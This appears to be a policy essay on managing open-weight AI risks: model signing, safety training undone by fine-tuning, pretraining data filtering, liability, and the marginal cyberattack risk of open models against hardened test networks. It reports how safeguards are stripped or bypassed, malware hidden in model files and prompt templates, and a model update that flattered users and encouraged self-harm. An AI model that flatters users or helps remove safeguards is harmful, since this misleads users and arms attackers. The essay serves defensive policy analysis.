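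A company that keeps its model's weights private can change the model for everyone who uses it. In April 2025 OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users too much and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop offering the download, but people could still use and share the copies they already had.

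### Securing the supply chain

The analogy works best for the supply chain. Developers share models through hubs such as Hugging Face, much as programmers share libraries through package repositories, and CISA urged the hubs to adopt the security principles it had helped write for those repositories. According to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), until recently a hub gave users no indication that an uploaded model matched the one its developer had trained.

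Model signing lets people check that the model they download is the one its developer signed. The developer's software computes a short digital fingerprint of the model's files and signs it with a key or a verified identity. Whoever downloads the model computes the fingerprint again and compares it with the signed one. If anyone has changed even one weight since the signing, the check fails.

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes how Google tried automatic signing on its Kaggle hub. By September 2026 the signing project had added tests of whether other tools follow its specification, but was still working on signatures for datasets, according to OpenSSF (2026). So the data and labelling that Ramaswami wanted to secure are lagging behind finished models in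 signing.

A signature shows who published a model and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the publisher is honest. For *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a program for taking over Windows computers at the end of the model file. The attacker later altered the template that formats users' prompts so that the model would print the command to unpack the program. Both versions would have passed a signature check if the attacker had signed them. Five in more than three million is reassuring, but the scan was for hidden malware and could have missed a model with harmful behavior trained into its weights.

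Some of the risk comes from ordinary software. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports three flaws in a library for loading models. The flaws let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded a model from it. The lessons of open source security apply unchanged here, because the library's users have good reason to install a fix.

Hubs also have to decide what to host. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. Its policy bans models designed for attacks, and in October it took down one that its creator had marketed for "offensive cyber", but many similar ones remained. Signing does not help with these models, because their publishers describe them accurately.

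### Whether safeguards last

Ramaswami's post says that developers can build safeguards into open models "so that they are easier to protect from misuse". Two jointly written texts that bear his name give less reason for optimism. The 2023 brief says that malicious actors "can easily remove safety guardrails". *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) also acknowledges that users can train safeguards away, and that a developer cannot withdraw a released model or monitor it well.

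CISA's division of harms resolves much of this conflict. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) says that users can trivially disable content filters and other add-on safeguards, but these still help against accidents and unsophisticated abusers. The hospital will leave its filter on, but the sentence in Ramaswami's post is wrong about a determined blackmailer, who will remove his.

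The hospital, however, may accidentally weaken the model's safety training, because fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can erode it, as Tse and colleagues note. It would need to test the model again after fine-tuning. And an unskilled blackmailer does not need to remove the safeguards himself if he can download a copy from which somebody else has already removed them. With thousands of such copies available, add-on safeguards probably stop fewer casual abusers than the institute's post suggests.

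Researchers have tried to make safety training survive deliberate attack, with limited success. The institute found that people could defeat current methods in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make safeguards harder to remove. The best defences hold for only several hundred steps of fine-tuning when other researchers attack them. Even if a defence held for thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to remove it.

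The most promising approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, as CISA had suggested. A model that never learned the material has no hidden knowledge of it for fine-tuning to recover. In work by the institute, the research group EleutherAI and Oxford University, filtering was more than ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training. It took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, although the filter also removed many harmless documents.

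A user can get around filtering by giving the model a textbook to answer from. Filtering also seems to work better for whole fields of technical knowledge than for general tendencies such as producing abuse, and nobody yet knows whether it can separate skills for attacking computers from skills for defending them. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* reported that filtering was effective and selective in models of proteins, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Filtering is still the closest thing to "secure by default" for open weights, but a developer would be unwise to rely on it alone.

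A careful developer therefore judges a release by what the model can do once its safeguards are removed. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company did this in 2025 by fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Z.AI let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. That gave defenders some time, but the model that Hugging Face took down in October was a version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed.

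### Rules for all developers

*Considerations for governing open foundation models*, a 2024 paper in *Science* by Bommasani, Kapoor, Ramaswami and seven others, argues that laws about what happens after a model's release can fall hardest on open developers, because they lose control of the model once it is released. Most proposals do not mention open models by name, the paper notes, but may still affect open and closed models unevenly.

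According to their 2023 brief of the same title, making developers liable for later misuse would hold an open developer responsible for what strangers do with modified copies, while a closed developer can monitor its users and cut them off. An open developer may also be unable to comply with a law requiring watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify AI output, because current watermarks for text do not survive fine-tuning.

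Copyright discourages developers from publishing their training data, because one that does is easier to sue than one that hides its data, even if both used the same material. CISA says outsiders need this openness to check a model. The brief suggests that mandatory disclosure might help in some cases, presumably because developers could no longer gain an advantage through secrecy.

The case for common rules is also strong. MacCarthy (2026) objects in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that a voluntary federal safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models. He argues that a company's duty to reduce foreseeable risks should not depend on a business decision to publish the weights. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got into an outside company's systems during a test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in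 testing version 1.2 less rigorously just because its weights would be public.

He would also ban models that fail their assessments, and enforce the ban through hubs and cloud companies that US law can reach. The ban would deter ordinary businesses and many casual abusers, but would do less against a well-equipped group that had already downloaded the weights.

Liability is also justified because, without it, victims bear the harm from a release that benefits the developer. The developer is also the last party able to test the model before copies spread. A heavier burden on open developers is not necessarily unfair, since they chose a form of release that gives up some controls, but they should be able to meet it. Both open and closed developers can test a model before release, including with its safeguards removed, but only a closed developer can police what users do later. A reasonable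 compromise would make developers liable for skipping those tests, but not for every later misuse by strangers.

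## Marginal risk: do open-weight models make cyberattacks easier?

Testing an open-weight model before release shows what it can do, but not how much it adds to the search engines, free hacking tools and some access to closed models that attackers already have. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, the February 2024 paper led by Kapoor and Bommasani, with Ramaswami as fifth named author, calls this addition the model's marginal risk.

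For example, a language model can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but so can the public internet. If that is all the model does, its marginal risk is small, however dangerous the information is. Marginal risk also depends on whether an open model is compared with having no such model or with a closed release of the same model. The paper allows both comparisons and warns against assuming that closed models are safe, since their safeguards also fail.

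### Six steps from computer security

The paper's framework for estimating marginal risk is based on threat modelling, in which security specialists work out who might attack a system, how they would do it and what already stands in their way. It has six steps. The authors applied them to the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, as things stood in early 2024:

1. Identify the threat. Attackers use AI to search software for flaws. They might be individual hackers, small groups or states.
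2. Describe the risk without open models. Attackers already had free tools for finding flaws. They need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything. They can also search their own software first and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. The authors knew of no malicious user who had successfully automated the search with an open model. Developers can monitor closed models better, but they would struggle to tell an attacker's search from a defender's.
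5. Judge how easily defenders could respond. Researchers had already used language models to extend OSS-Fuzz, a tool that tests open source software automatically. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved.

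"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" concluded that the marginal risk of cyberattacks was low at the time. It found considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce and had already caused harm. Defences also looked weak, since the models could run on ordinary phones and laptops.

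The paper also uses the framework to review seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, including phishing, disinformation and biological weapons. It finds the analysis incomplete in six. According to the paper, this does not mean that those studies were wrong, only that none of them is enough by itself to show that open models increase the risk. These gaps don't show that the risk is low, either. One study per kind of misuse is also a small sample for judging a whole field.

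CISA was more confident in the 2024 post that Ramaswami summarised. Security specialists had argued for decades over whether to publish tools that help both attackers and defenders. CISA described a general consensus that defenders gain more, partly because attackers often get hold of such tools anyway. That reason is weaker for AI, because a hacker skilled enough to write his own scanning tool still can't train a leading AI model.

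### Do defenders still have better tools?

As of December 2026, the most capable models are still closed, and defenders have had early access to some of them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave the model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

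Access was uneven, though. The National Security Agency had Mythos Preview that April, but CISA did not, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. Smaller organisations will probably wait longer for access. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* proposes that companies give tools, money and expertise to open source projects, small businesses and utilities. In 2021, Ramaswami wanted government to do something similar for maintainers.

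Defenders' advantage is also temporary. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which the research group Epoch AI published in October, Lee and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on their index of hacking ability, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had published a similar estimate in July. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from short tasks and the seven-month figure from long simulated attacks. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

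The lag can be shorter for a particular ability. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues say that, like Mythos Preview, it can build complete attacks on its own. They also got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique. They work for Anthropic, which has an interest in making open-weight rivals look dangerous. But Epoch AI also ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models, so at least its strength is not in doubt.

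Open-weight models add risk partly by making attacks cheaper. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with two of Anthropic's closed models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. An attacker who can afford dozens of attempts with a weaker model may not need the best one.

Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued in June that progress in open-weight models had made it irrelevant whether Mythos was restricted. That goes too far, since a few months were enough for defenders to find thousands of flaws. But the 2024 paper's first assumption now holds only for a limited time after each closed model appears, and only for defenders who can get access to it.

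### The balance between attack and defence

The assumption that the balance would not shift dramatically looks weaker. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, without human help. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weaknesses for models to find, and specialists from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped review its design. As recently as April, Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

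*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs against a network that AISI had spent five months building. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had expected the network to hold for much longer.

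The conditions favoured the models in several ways, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets out:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.
- The network had automated protection, but no person or AI was responding to alarms.
- One set of Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.
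- A mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.
- The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, so it did not resemble most companies' systems.

Probably the biggest caveat is that no one was responding to the intrusion. A median run lasts 15 hours or more, and a security team might notice an intruder in that time. An earlier outside test, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, was also less alarming, since the model found serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Zero Energy shows that hardening alone no longer makes a network safe, but it doesn't show that the same models would beat a company with a well-staffed security team.

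Both models are closed, so the result is not direct evidence of the marginal risk of open-weight models. Its relevance depends on how soon an open-weight model can do the same.

### How long the head start might last

The table gives the month in which an open-weight model would catch up if the lag stayed the same and applied to the kind of attack that AISI tested. It uses the shortest lag that AISI measured and the two ends of Epoch AI's range. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026).

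| Closed model | 4-month lag | 6-month lag | 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | January 2027 | March 2027 | April 2027 |
| A model released in December 2026 | April 2027 | June 2027 | July 2027 |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. AISI says its measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the largest recent jumps. The lag in average test scores may also differ from the lag in the ability to break into a hardened network.

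On these numbers, defenders have until about June or July 2027 to prepare for an open-weight model that matches a December model. The first row is more urgent because GPT-6 Astra also solved Zero Energy. The deadline for that level of ability is March or April, or January if the lag is only four months. By then, defenders would need to find the flaws that the closed model can find, write and install the fixes, and replace or isolate equipment that no longer gets fixes. The open-weight model could still find any known flaw that hadn't been fixed.

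### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The remaining assumption was that defenders would invest in using AI, and many have. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used open source operating system, had received patches for more than a thousand flaws in a month, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several leading models to search a test copy of their own research platform for configuration mistakes, and found and fixed several real ones.

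The work that follows discovery is slower. Someone has to confirm each flaw, write a fix that doesn't break anything, publish it and get users to install it. AI tools have sped up discovery so much that flaws, such as the 10,000 that Anthropic's partners found, pile up at these later steps. The backlog is likely to be worst in projects with few maintainers, for the reasons Ramaswami gave in 2021.

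Publishing a security fix can help attackers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could work out attacks on the Firefox browser from fixes that its developer, Mozilla, had published but not yet delivered to users, using about $1,000 of computing power. Skilled people could already do this, but an open-weight model makes it cheap, and no provider can block the attacker by suspending an account. This is one of the clearest cases of marginal risk in 2026, although it comes from an experiment, not a real attack.

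Many organisations that have to install the fixes already have weak security. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to old weaknesses that AI can now find. The investment assumption therefore holds for large software makers, but much less for the organisations that use their products.

### What attackers are doing with open models

In 2024 the authors knew of no successful misuse of this kind. There is now some evidence from real attacks. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). It said attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper, and attributed the lower cost largely to widely available attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

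The resellers sell illicit access to models, so if open-weight models disappeared, some attackers would buy from resellers instead. Only part of the rise therefore counts as marginal risk, and the NCSC does not say how large that part is. The rise came soon after the release of GLM-5.3, which suggests a link, but attack software and closed models were improving at the same time.

The attack software is also a dual-use tool. It was designed for red teaming, in which an organisation hires testers to attack its own systems, and criminals then adopted it. This doesn't refute CISA's claim about such tools, since CISA accepted that attackers would use them too, but the claim depends on defenders continuing to gain more than attackers do. Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, argued in September that AI would favour attackers in the short term because defenders cannot yet use it as freely, according to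 Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026).

But the NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, that their activity was easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of it. So an open-weight model probably helps a state agency with its own specialists less than it helps a criminal with modest skills and a small budget, who gains mainly against organisations that have neglected basic security. Rating the marginal risk "low" was reasonable in 2024, but for cyberattacks that rating is now out of date. "Moderate and rising" fits the evidence better, though the size of the risk is still quite uncertain.

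### Who has to prove what

One criticism of the framework is that it puts the burden of proof on the people who warn of harm. Step four requires evidence that open models add to the risk, and the best evidence is an attack that has already happened. By then, the developer cannot recall the model. The NCSC reported the rise in attacks about three months after GLM-5.3 came out, so a developer who had waited for such evidence would already have released the model.

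Comparing each model with what already exists can also hide a trend. If every new open-weight model is slightly better than the last, each one adds little risk, but the total may grow a great deal over two years. Anyone using the framework should therefore also compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in early 2024.

Kapoor and Bommasani anticipated part of this criticism. They wrote that the risk would change as models and defences improved, and they intended others to reapply the framework as that happened. They also said that it could not settle whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the risks against the benefits or account for unforeseen dangers. Their reply works if people rerun the analysis before each major release. Testing the model with its safeguards removed can provide evidence for step four before anyone is harmed. The criticism is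 fairer when somebody cites the 2024 verdict as a lasting finding about open models.

### Publishing code and preventing flaws

If AI can read code cheaply and continuously, public bodies that publish their software may be tempted to hide it. Hiding it would deprive some attackers of an easy source of clues, but it wouldn't affect copies that people have already made, and it would shut out volunteers and researchers who report flaws. It also wouldn't fix the weaknesses that the NCSC describes, such as a forgotten key or an unprotected connection to a live system, which attackers can often find without the source code. The Firefox experiment supports keeping the details of a security fix private until users can install it, and shortening that wait. A public body could do this and still publish the rest of its code.

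Another response is to stop flaws from getting into software. Corridor, which Ramaswami co-founded in 2025 with the former Senate staffer Jack Cable, aims to prevent flaws as AI writes code. This fits CISA's advice to make software secure by design, and it avoids the patching problem, because a flaw that never reaches users needs no update. It can't help with flaws already in old code, such as the one that was in Log4j for eight years. Corridor also has a commercial interest in the idea that AI-written code needs extra protection, so the best evidence for its approach would be an independent comparison of flaws in its customers' software and in similar software elsewhere.
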